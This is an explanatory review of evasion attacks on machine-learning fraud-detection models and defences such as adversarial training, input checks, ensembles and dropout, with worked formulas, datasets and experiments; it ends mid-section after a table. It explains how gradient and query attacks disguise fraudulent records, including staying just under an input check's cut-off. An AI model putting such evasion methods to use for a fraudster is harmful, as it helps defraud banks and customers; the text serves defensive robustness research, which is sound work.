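# Defences against evasion attacks on fraud-detection models: adversarial training, input checks, ensembles and ordinary regularisation

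## How fraud models are attacked and how robustness is measured

Banks, card processors and online lenders screen transactions with machine-learning models because there are too many for people to read one by one. The models learn from past records with known outcomes and give each new record a score. As with most trained classifiers, a small change to the right fields of a record can move its score a long way. In an evasion attack, someone alters a fraudulent record at the time of decision so that the trained model passes it as legitimate. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences on financial data, cites worldwide card-fraud losses of 33.41 billion dollars for 2024, which include fraud that involved no attack on a model.

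Whether a defence against evasion appears to work depends heavily on how the test was set up, and the tests are hard to follow without a basic understanding of the fraud model.

### The model and its threshold

A fraud model's input is a row in a table. Some fields describe the transaction, such as the amount, the hour, the merchant and the type of card. Others are aggregates over past behaviour, such as a customer's average spending over the last month. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), which has a co-author at the payments company Worldline, notes that fraud detection usually relies on such aggregates. The rest of the row is information that the institution holds and the customer cannot edit, such as credit-bureau entries and internal risk scores.

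The model outputs a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of fraud. The institution sets a threshold, and a transaction that scores above it is blocked or sent to a human investigator. Because nearly all training records are legitimate, scores tend to be low and the threshold is usually well below 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a Sony study by Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), gives an example from credit data rather than fraud data. It uses the German Credit dataset, which holds 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them bad risks. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 raised the share of bad risks that the model caught on validation data from 38.1% to 95.2%.

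The threshold also matters for measuring attacks. Cartella and colleagues first ran three attacks with off-the-shelf software that used a threshold of 0.5 and stopped altering a record once its score fell below that. None of the altered records got past the model's real, lower threshold, so the model looked perfectly robust. When they gave the software the real threshold, the same attacks succeeded on every bad risk that the model had caught, even under rules that kept values realistic and left uneditable fields unchanged.

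### Evasion, poisoning and the use of gradients

In a poisoning attack, the fraudster plants or alters records in the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, whereas in an evasion attack, the fraudster manipulates the input to a model that is already trained. Lunghi and colleagues concentrate on evasion. They argue that outsiders can rarely reach a bank's training set, and that the daily volume of transactions is so large that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough of them to shift the model. However, they note that frequent retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate weight, which would make poisoning easier than the volume suggests.

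The strongest laboratory attacks are gradient-based. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ so as to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the score for record x is far from its true label y. The attacker holds θ fixed and differentiates with respect to x instead. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per feature, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that feature makes the model more wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

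x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every feature up or down by the same amount ε. In a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, this shifts the output by a total of εmn. With 30 features, an average weight of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the log-odds of fraud fall by 1.5, which lowers a score of 0.50 to about 0.18.

A single step is only as good as the assumption that the loss is close to a straight line around x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relaxes the assumption by taking many smaller steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one:

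xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y))]

Here Π is the projection, which returns any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became a standard test. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, so the conjecture is much less certain for tables with many categories and fixed fields.

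The perturbation budget ε can be interpreted only if the units of the features are known. FraudBench standardises numeric fields (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and sets ε = 0.1, so an attacker may move each field by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. If payment amounts have a standard deviation of 250 euros, the attacker may add or subtract up to 25 euros. Two studies that use the same ε but scale their features differently have therefore tested different attacks. One-hot encoding turns a categorical field, such as card type, into one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. A budget of 0.1 can change these values to 0.9 and 0.1, which match no real card type. The budget also doesn't measure how much money an attack costs a fraudster. FraudBench describes its attack as a stress test and leaves attacker costs to future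 work.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker has neither and mainly relies on queries or transfer. In a query attack, the attacker submits records and observes the model's output. Some query attacks need the model's score (ZOO, for example, estimates the gradient from it), while others, such as HopSkipJump, need only the decision to accept or reject. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, runs a white-box attack against it, and submits the altered records to the target. The transfer rate is the share of records fooling the substitute that also fool the target. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, also lists a grey-box setting,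 in which the attacker has, for example, the training data but not the parameters.

Black-box attacks are also needed to test tree models. Many fraud teams use gradient-boosted decision trees, commonly implemented with XGBoost. A tree model's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow, and tests have to use queries or transfer attacks instead.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the other way round. White-box results therefore describe the worst case, and a working fraudster usually faces much harder conditions. Lunghi and colleagues note that every probe uses up part of a limited stock of stolen cards, and that the fraudster learns little from a payment that goes through, because an investigator may still block the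 card later. They add that the model may also have changed since the last probe, because institutions keep adapting it to new spending habits.

### Why images are a poor guide

Most of these methods come from image recognition. Dyrmishi and colleagues review 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data and classify 13 as adaptations of image methods. Transactions lack three properties of photographs: every pixel is a number on the same scale, an attacker can set any pixel, and a tiny change to all of them leaves the picture looking the same.

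The fields in a record have meanings and often constrain each other. A 36-month loan of 10,000 dollars at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of about 332 dollars, so a simple rule can reject a record that gives 300 before the model runs. An altered record is valid if it still satisfies the rules of its domain. An attack can enforce these rules at every step, which changes the results a great deal. The distance between two records is also a poor measure of how much their meaning differs. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application that changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field differs, but the applicant is now a different risk, so a changed decision would be correct.

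Attackers also cannot change many of the fields. A borrower can state a different loan amount or purpose but cannot rewrite the credit-bureau file. The fields that an attacker can change are called mutable features. Aggregates over a card's payments are partly mutable, because the fraudster controls the next payment but not the earlier ones. Lunghi and colleagues observe that the attacker has to find a real transaction that, combined with the card's history, produces the feature values the attack needs, and that such a transaction is often very hard to find or does not exist.

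An "imperceptible" change means something different for transactions than for images. Investigators check certain fields of a transaction first, so Cartella and colleagues measured the size of a change by how likely a reviewer is to notice it. Attackers also benefit from only one kind of error, which is fraud classified as legitimate.

Carlini and colleagues accept that changes bounded by a small ε match real threats poorly, but defend studying them because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That inference looks doubtful for fraud data. A real fraudster can change only a few fields, so a model might fail when PGD changes hundreds of columns at once and still withstand realistic attackers. A model that withstands changes within ε might also fail against a real fraudster, who can cut a payment from 900 euros to 90, many times any usual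 ε, if the smaller theft is still worthwhile.

### Measuring performance when fraud is rare

When fraud is rare, a successful attack can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose 170 of 100,000 card transactions (0.17%) are fraudulent. A model that catches 136 of the frauds and wrongly flags 340 legitimate payments makes 374 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.63%. A program that approves every transaction has a higher accuracy, 99.83%, though it catches no fraud. If an attacker disguises all 136 frauds that the model used to catch, the model no longer catches any, but its accuracy falls by only 0.14 percentage points, to 99.49%.

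The damage also shows in recall and precision, which both drop to zero under the attack. Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, here 136 of 170, or 80%, before the attack. Precision is the share of alerts that are really fraud, here 136 of 476, or about 29%. Both depend on the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) does not, because the curve plots precision against recall over all possible thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of positives, which is 0.0017 in this example but 0.20 on data where a fifth of the records are positive, so comparing PR-AUCs from different datasets is not very informative. The more familiar area under the ROC curve replaces precision with the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate transactions that trigger alerts. In the example that rate is 340 out of 99,830, or 0.34%, which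 looks excellent although seven alerts in ten are false. Machine Learning Mastery's *Imbalanced Classification with the Fraudulent Credit Card Transactions Dataset* quotes the publishers of the card-fraud dataset most used in this field, who recommend PR-AUC because of the imbalance.

Robust PR-AUC is the same area computed on attacked inputs. It can fall below the level of a random ranking, because an attack pushes frauds down the list and, if it also alters legitimate records, pushes those up. A ranking with every positive below every negative scores roughly half the share of positives. Other studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of altered records that the model gets wrong, or robust accuracy, which is plain accuracy on attacked inputs. The success rate is informative when it is measured on frauds that the model caught before the attack. Robust accuracy over a whole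 test set has the same problem as the 99.49% figure.

### The public datasets

Four public datasets recur in this literature. The sizes and rates below are those that Zeng and colleagues give in FraudBench.

| Dataset | Records | Positive share | What a positive record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | Fraudulent card payment |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Fraudulent online payment |
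| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Fraudulent card payment, simulated |
| LCLD (Lending Club) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Loan default |

According to OpenML, a public repository of datasets, CCFD covers two days of payments by European cardholders in September 2013 and contains 492 frauds. To protect confidentiality, its publishers ran the inputs through principal component analysis, which produced columns that mix the original fields. Outsiders cannot tell which of these columns a fraudster could change, or whether an altered row describes a possible payment. If a researcher holds out a fifth of the data for testing, the test set will contain only about 98 frauds.

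IEEE-CIS has 392 raw fields, some of them readable categories such as the type of card. Sparkov comes from a simulator, so its frauds follow patterns that a programmer chose. In the Lending Club data (LCLD), a positive record is a borrower who failed to repay. Most such borrowers were presumably honest, so results on LCLD are at best a stand-in for results on fraud. Researchers use the data anyway because the fields have names, obey arithmetic rules such as the instalment formula, and divide fairly cleanly into what the borrower states and what the lender looks up.

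### The defences, and the rule for judging one

Adversarial training adds altered records to the training data, keeping their true labels, and generates new ones as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a minimisation around a maximisation. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that causes the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) for each record x with true label y. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which chooses the model parameters θ to minimise the average of these largest losses over all records.

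An input check is a rule that runs before the model and rejects or corrects records with impossible or extreme values. The check in FraudBench resets any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the mean to that limit. An ensemble combines the scores of several models into one, in the hope that a change that gets past one model will not get past the rest. FraudBench averages the scores of a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a small neural network. Ordinary regularisation involves no attacker; people use it to prevent overfitting, and any protection against evasion would be a side benefit. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training, a weight penalty penalises large weights, and early stopping ends training once performance on held-out data stops improving.

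Evaluators should judge a defence by attacking the defended model with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues base this rule on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century maxim of cryptography that designers should assume the adversary knows how the system works, and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker constructs it after the defence is complete and uses everything there is to know about the defence. For example, an input check that cuts values off at three standard deviations stops an attack that exceeds that limit, but an attacker who knows the rule can stay at 2.9.

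A common shortcut that breaks the rule is to attack the undefended model, save the altered records and feed them to the defended one. This measures how well the attack transfers between the two models, and a defence can do well simply by making its model different from the one attacked. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect success against other attackers.

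Running PGD directly on the defended model can also overstate its robustness. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradient, so the attack fails even though harmful inputs still exist (this is gradient masking). Query attacks or a different loss function can often find them. It helps to run several attacks and to count a record as safe only if every one of them fails. If one attack flips 60 of 100 frauds, another flips 50, and between them they flip 80 different records, the defence holds on 20, whereas the stronger attack alone would suggest 40. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines thirteen published defences, using each one's paper and source code to find reasons it might still fail and then building an attack for it. It adds that a poor evaluation does not make the underlying technique worthless.

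For fraud models the rule needs two additions. First, the attack has to stay within the threat model that the defence claims to cover, which here includes the mutable features and the validity rules as well as ε. Second, the score on unaltered data should appear next to the robust one, because a defence that lowers accuracy causes more false alarms and missed ordinary frauds every day. If evasion attacks turn out to be rare, as Lunghi and colleagues warn they may be, the institution accepts those extra errors for very little benefit.

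## What theory says about dropout, weight penalties and adversarial training

Adversarial training and dropout both train a model on distorted records. Dropout distorts them at random, whereas adversarial training uses an attack to find the most damaging distortion. A few lines of algebra give the effects of this difference in a linear model and explain why a method that prevents overfitting can still leave the model open to evasion. Only some of these results carry over to neural networks.

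### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The goal that Mądry and colleagues set for adversarial training, a minimisation around a maximisation, has this formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training records, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. In the standard version, S contains every change within the budget ε. A bank could narrow S to changes that affect only mutable features and leave the record valid.

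Training alternates between searching for δ and updating θ. For each batch of records, an attack such as PGD searches for the δ that most increases the loss at the current θ. Training then updates θ using the loss at x + δ instead of the loss at x. The attack can also be FGSM, which reduces the search to a single step.

Training has succeeded if the formula's value is close to zero, because hardly any record then has a permitted change that causes a large loss, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. This guarantee covers only changes within S and assumes that the inner search finds the true maximum. If the attack used in training is weak, the training loss will be lower than the true worst-case loss.

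### The worst change to a linear model

In logistic regression the inner problem has an exact solution, so no search is needed. The label y is +1 for a fraud and −1 for a legitimate payment. The model multiplies each feature in x by a weight in w, sums the results and adds a constant b to get the log-odds of fraud, w·x + b. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the log-odds have the same sign as y. The loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), shrinks as the margin grows, so the attacker wants the smallest possible margin.

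A change δ adds y(w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d) to the margin. Each term involves only one feature, which lets the attacker deal with the fields one at a time. For a fraud, the best move is to lower a feature by ε if its weight is positive and raise it by ε if its weight is negative. Each feature then takes ε times its absolute weight off the margin. Together they take off ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the loss under the worst permitted change is

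log(1 + exp(−margin + ε‖w‖₁))

FGSM makes exactly these moves, so here its single step finds the true maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, although the sign in their printed formula is right only for records labelled +1. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

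Suppose a fraud model has four standardised features with weights 1.2, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4. The absolute weights sum to 3.0, so an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1 can lower a fraud's log-odds by 0.30. If the bank blocks payments that score above 0.20, a fraud that scored 0.25 drops to 0.198 and goes through. An attacker who can change only the second and third features can lower the log-odds by 0.14, which leaves the score at about 0.225, so the bank still blocks the payment.

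The shift depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every fraud. A bank that expected every fraudster to use the full budget could lower its threshold from 0.20 to about 0.156 and catch exactly the frauds it caught before. But it would also falsely flag every legitimate payment that scores between those two values.

Adversarial training can lower this price by choosing weights with a smaller absolute sum, and it gives up weak features first. An attacker who alters both classes can push frauds and legitimate payments towards each other by ε each, which closes a gap of 2ε. Minimising the worst-case loss accordingly gives a weight of zero to any feature on which the averages of the two classes differ by less than 2ε. (Poorly fitted records count for more in these averages.)

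### Random noise as a test and as a defence

Now suppose a separate coin flip decides whether each of the four features moves up or down by 0.1. The average shift in the log-odds is zero, and its standard deviation is 0.1 times the square root of the sum of squared weights, about 0.16. Of the sixteen possible combinations, only the attacker's lowers the fraud's score from 0.25 to below 0.20. A bank that tested its model with these random changes would therefore see it block this fraud fifteen times out of sixteen on average.

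The difference between the worst-case shift and a random one grows with the number of features. With d features of equal weight m, the worst-case shift is εmd and the standard deviation of the random shift is εm√d, so their ratio is √d. For 537 features, about the size of the IEEE-CIS data after processing, the ratio is about 23. Even a random change three standard deviations in the attacker's favour, which happens about once in 740 tries, produces only 13% of the worst-case shift. The ratio is largest when the weights are equal. If a few features carry most of the weight, it is closer to the ratio for a model with only those features.

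Resistance to random noise is therefore very weak evidence of resistance to an attack. Adding random noise during training is also a weak defence. The worst permitted change raises the loss on the example fraud by 0.233, from 1.386 to 1.619. Random changes of ±0.1 raise it by only about 0.0024 on average, because upward and downward shifts nearly cancel, so training with them has very little effect on the weights.

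Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the point in a control experiment on handwritten digits with maxout networks, a type of neural network. A network trained with random noise of ±ε on every pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM-altered images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% for an adversarially trained network, which was also larger.

### Dropout as an adaptive penalty

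Dropout acts like random noise, but its distortions are much larger. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) analyses it for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. These models have no hidden units, so dropout removes input features instead. It sets each feature of each record to zero with probability q and divides the surviving features by 1 − q, which keeps every feature's average at its true value.

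Averaging the loss over all possible deletions gives the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The logistic loss has a part that is a straight line in the log-odds and a part that curves upwards. Deletions leave the straight part unchanged on average, because the average of the distorted record is the record itself. They raise the average of the curved part, and the rise depends mainly on how much the deletions make the log-odds vary. To a second-order approximation, the penalty for logistic regression is

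½ · q/(1 − q) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²

where pᵢ is the model's score for record i and xᵢⱼ is the value of its feature j. An ordinary L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Here each squared weight also depends on how large the feature is and how unsure the model is about the records in which it appears, which is why Wager and colleagues describe the penalty as adaptive. They found the approximation close to the true penalty for most of a training run on newsgroup posts, with some deterioration as the predictions became very confident.

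The penalty can be large. If the example fraud has a value of 1 in all four features and q = 0.5, each feature either disappears or doubles. The approximate penalty for this record is then 0.244, and exact averaging over the sixteen possible patterns gives about 0.225. The attack with ε = 0.1 raised the loss on the same record by almost the same amount, 0.233.

The two increases nevertheless penalise different properties of the model. The dropout penalty grows with squared weights, so small weights add very little to it. A model with one feature of weight 1 has the same sum of squared weights as a model with a hundred features of weight 0.1. If all the features have the same typical size, the dropout penalty is about the same for both models, but the sum of absolute weights is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. An attacker who can move every feature by ε can therefore shift the second model's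 score ten times as far.

Dropout's penalty also does not depend on the labels. The factor p(1 − p) is large when the model is unsure and close to zero when it is confident, whether or not it is right. If the model scores a fraud at 0.01, the factor is 0.0099, so dropout adds almost nothing to the loss even though the model is badly wrong. Adversarial training with the example weights raises the loss on the same fraud by nearly 0.30, the full shift, because the attack depends on the label and lowers the fraud's score further.

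Dropout has an advantage for features that are rarely active but highly informative. It does not penalise a feature's weight on records where the feature is zero, so the weight can stay large. Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On test records with at least one active useful feature, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with an L2 penalty. Fraud data may well contain such features, for example a flag for an unusual combination of merchant and country. However, a large weight on one flag is risky if the fraudster can clear the flag, because that single change removes the whole weight from the score.

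### Why smaller weights do not make a linear model safer

A weight penalty does not protect the model if it only shrinks all the weights and the bias in proportion. The attack shifts the log-odds by ε‖w‖₁, so halving w and b halves that shift, but it also halves every log-odds value. The decision boundary stays in the same place, and the same attack still crosses it.

In the example, the fraud that scored 0.25 now scores 0.366, or 0.332 after the attack. To flag the same payments as before, the bank must raise its threshold from 0.20 to 0.333, so the attacked fraud still gets through, as it did with the original weights. The new weights also leave the ranking of payments unchanged, with or without the attack, so PR-AUC and robust PR-AUC stay the same.

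The attack now changes the score by only 0.034, compared with 0.052 before. A researcher who measured robustness by how far scores move, or by the size of the input gradient, would record an improvement even though every decision is the same. Robustness depends on the distance to the decision boundary relative to the size of the attack. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, this means comparing |w·x + b − t|, where t is the log-odds of the threshold, with ε‖w‖₁. A penalty can improve robustness only by changing the proportions between the weights. Most penalties change these somewhat, so their effect on robustness depends on which weights they shrink most.

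### Penalties that match the attacker

For some models and some attackers, a weight penalty is a form of robust training. A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes w·x + b, as logistic regression does, but uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that minimising the total hinge loss plus c‖w‖ gives exactly the same classifier as minimising the total hinge loss under the worst disturbance of the data with total size c.

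The penalty has to use the norm that is dual to the one that measures the disturbance. The dual norm of w is the largest shift in w·x that a disturbance of size 1 can cause. For the four-weight model and a budget of 0.1, the three usual ways of measuring size give these results:

| Limit on the attacker | Best attack | Shift in log-odds | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feature moves by more than 0.1 | Move all four by 0.1 | 0.30 | Sum of absolute weights (L1) |
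| Euclidean length of the change is at most 0.1 | Move each in proportion to its weight | 0.16 | Euclidean length of the weights (L2) |
| All movements together add up to at most 0.1 | Move only the first feature | 0.12 | Largest absolute weight (L∞) |

The equivalence requires data that no linear boundary can separate without error, which is true of most fraud data. It also gives the adversary one budget for the whole dataset. The proof shows that an optimal attack uses this entire budget on a single misclassified record, raising its loss by exactly c‖w‖. The formula of Mądry and colleagues instead gives every record its own full budget. With the hinge loss, the two formulations coincide only if no record's margin exceeds 1 and c equals ε times the number of records.

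Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each record too conservative, since it allows the worst disturbance to hit every record at once. That objection is fair when the disturbance is measurement error, but less convincing for evasion, because each fraudster alters their own transaction without having to share a budget. The theorem does explain why regularised linear models tend to be somewhat robust, but it assumes a budget shared across records, which does not match the attackers a bank faces.

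The table also suggests that the best penalty depends on how many features the attacker changes. Suppose two models separate ordinary frauds from legitimate payments equally well. Model A puts a weight of 2 on one feature, while model B puts a weight of 1 on each of four features, so both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 2. An attacker who can move a single feature by 0.5 shifts A's score by 1.0 and B's by 0.5, so spreading the weight evenly halves the damage. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.1 shifts A's score by 0.2 and B's by 0.4, so spreading the weight doubles the damage.

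Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested this in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, using several SVMs that differed only in their penalty. The data were spam emails, described by the presence or absence of 200 terms, and PDF files with and without malware, described by counts of 114 keywords. The attacker changed as few terms or keywords as possible, and could only add keywords to the PDF files, since removing them might break the file. The SVM with the L∞ penalty, which favours equal weights, lost performance most slowly as the number of changes grew. Two reservations are that the tuning procedure explicitly rewarded even weights and that the test sets were small, with about 500 records each.

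Demontis and colleagues recommend the standard SVM, with its L2 penalty, against attackers who change many features slightly. Their only experimental support is one image of a handwritten 9, on which the standard SVM withstood such an attack better than the L∞ version. The recommendation otherwise rests on the duality argument.

Even weights are the better defence against a fraudster, who usually controls few fields, while a small L1 norm is better against PGD with a budget on every column, which changes every field. A penalty chosen for its results against PGD could therefore be the wrong one to use against fraudsters. Neither kind of penalty allows for some fields being easier for an attacker to change than others.

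*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, sets an upper and a lower bound on each weight during SVM training. If an attacker changes K features by one unit each, the shift in the model's score per changed feature cannot exceed the average of the K largest absolute weights, so capping the weights also caps the effect of the changes. The bounds can differ between groups of features. A lender could set a tight bound for the stated purpose of a loan and a loose one for credit-bureau entries. However, the model then has to rely on many features, some of them redundant, which makes it slower and harder to interpret.

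Another defence against dense attacks processes the input and leaves the weights unchanged. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) proves that, for linear classifiers with randomly drawn weights, reducing the input to its few significant components cuts the effect of an attack to roughly K/N of its original size with high probability, where N is the number of dimensions and K is the number of components that carry the signal. If 20 of 500 components carry the signal, about 4% of the effect remains. Images can often be reduced to a few components in this way, but it is doubtful that transaction records can, especially when rare fields reveal the fraud.

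### Adversarial training compared with an L1 penalty

With a budget of ε on each feature, adversarial training of a logistic regression and an L1 penalty both involve the term ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the term is inside the loss in adversarial training but outside it in the penalty. Inside the loss, the term has little effect on records with a large margin.

In the four-weight example, a record with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.0067, and the attack raises it to 0.0091. An L1 penalty with coefficient ε adds 0.30 per record, whatever the record's margin. Adversarial training can therefore keep large weights where they produce wide margins, while the penalty keeps pulling them towards zero. In fraud data, most records are legitimate payments that the model classifies with a wide margin, so the adversarial term acts mainly on frauds and borderline payments. If the model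 is too simple to reach wide margins, however, the adversarial term stays large and adversarial training just makes the fit worse.

The difference grows with more than two classes and with hidden layers, because the L1 penalty then overestimates what an attacker can do. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25 on their digit networks. When they instead put an L1 penalty on the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train normally but did not reduce overfitting. This comparison concerns ordinary test error, so it does not show how well the penalised networks would have resisted an attack.

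### What carries over to deep networks

A neural network has no single weight vector, but for small changes to a record, the gradient of the loss at that record, ∇ₓL, plays the same role. The worst change within ε raises the loss by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇ₓL. The approximation holds as long as the network behaves like a linear model around the record. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the change must therefore not switch many units on or off. Changing the merchant category moves two columns by a full unit each, which may well be too large for the approximation.

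The halving argument holds exactly for any network whose last layer is linear. Halving that layer's weights and constant halves the log-odds of every possible input, altered or not, so the same alterations succeed as before once the bank adjusts its threshold. The contrast between random and chosen changes also holds, as the digit experiments with noise show.

The equivalence between penalties and robust training does not hold in the same form for kernel SVMs or deep networks. Xu and colleagues extended it to SVMs with kernels, which draw a linear boundary after transforming the data, but in that version the disturbance acts on the transformed data. In a deep network, a penalty on the weights limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change, and the effect on the whole network depends on how the layers combine. The penalty can still help. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018),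 a neural network that separated handwritten 8s from 9s had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under attack when the weight decay (an L2 penalty) was stronger. The fall in errors is better evidence of a benefit than the smaller gradients, because shrinking all the log-odds in proportion would have reduced the gradients without changing the errors.

*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) cites work showing that, in networks with one hidden layer, dropout amounts to a penalty on the nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. This penalty favours matrices with few independent directions. Other explanations treat dropout as practice on a harder task, and *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) mentions one that compares it to athletes training at altitude. These accounts concern overfitting and don't consider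 an attacker, so they give no particular reason to expect dropout to protect a model against inputs an attacker has deliberately changed.

Goodfellow and colleagues go further and state that dropout does not significantly reduce a network's vulnerability. Their evidence is that maxout networks trained with dropout still misclassified most attacked images. This shows that dropout was not sufficient, but finding out whether it helps at all would require an experiment comparing the same network with and without it.

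Unlike a linear model, a network with enough hidden units can keep its output nearly constant around each training record and still give different outputs to different records. Adversarial training can therefore help a network more than a linear model, if the network is large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer for this reason. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits but only 46% accurate on small colour photographs.

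In a neural network, the inner problem can no longer be solved exactly. Each attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low adversarial training loss does not prove that the model is robust. The outer problem is also harder, because gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best parameters.

Adversarial training also acts as a regulariser in deep networks. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained a 56-layer image network against attackers who could make increasingly large changes to the images. As the attacks grew stronger, the layers amplified input changes more evenly in all directions, and the gap between training and test performance narrowed, as one would expect from a regulariser. Sudden jumps in the output also became rarer, which improved robustness. However, the margins of the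 test images moved closer to zero, so more unaltered images ended up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary and accuracy on them fell. Robustness and accuracy can provably conflict in linear models, but Wen and colleagues doubt that the proof extends to neural networks. If a fraud model's scores crowded around its threshold in the same way, it would make more errors on unaltered cases.

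## Experiments on dropout and other ordinary regularisation

Researchers have claimed almost since the first evasion attacks that ordinary regularisation does not stop them. In the introduction to their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues write that general-purpose methods such as model averaging, pretraining and dropout bring no "significant reduction" in a model's vulnerability. Later papers often repeat the claim, but the evidence for it is uneven.

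Only the part about model averaging was tested directly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ensemble of twelve maxout networks on handwritten digits, each with a different random seed. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of digits when an FGSM attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. They did not test pretraining, a first round of training that usually uses unlabelled data. Their closest test was of a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, and it misclassified 97.5% of attacked digits.

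The dropout result was not compared with that of a network trained without dropout. The evidence is the attacked maxout network's 89.4% error rate, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The perturbations were also very large (ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1), and a modest benefit from dropout would be easier to see with smaller ones.

The same experiments suggest that adversarial training adds robustness beyond what dropout provides. Both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one used dropout, but the adversarially trained one was more robust.

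When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network adversarially, its error on ordinary validation images hardly changed from one round to the next, but its error on attacked validation images did. They therefore used the error on attacked images to decide when to stop training. A bank that monitors only the ordinary error, as standard early stopping does, cannot tell a more robust version of its model from a less robust one.

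### An ablation on network-intrusion data

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, made the missing comparison on tabular security data, attacking networks trained with and without dropout. Their models are network intrusion detection systems, which classify records of network traffic as benign or as part of an attack. The records resemble transactions in some ways: they have numeric and categorical fields, malicious ones are a minority, and someone has a motive to disguise them.

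The data come from a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of benign traffic and several kinds of attack, which had 123 features after one-hot encoding. elShehaby and Matrawy ranked the features by how well each separated the classes on its own, and built smaller sets from the top of the ranking. They standardised the numeric features and randomly discarded records from the larger classes to balance the training data. They then attacked networks of five depths with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started from the original record instead of a random point nearby.

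They measured the attack success rate, counting only changes from a correct prediction to a wrong one, and varied four design choices:

| Design choice | Settings | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 1 to 5 | Rises with depth |
| Input features | 12 to 123, in six sets | Rises from 30 features upwards |
| Activation function | ReLU, tanh, ELU | Clearly lowest with ReLU |
| Dropout | None, or a rate of 0.5 | Hardly changes |

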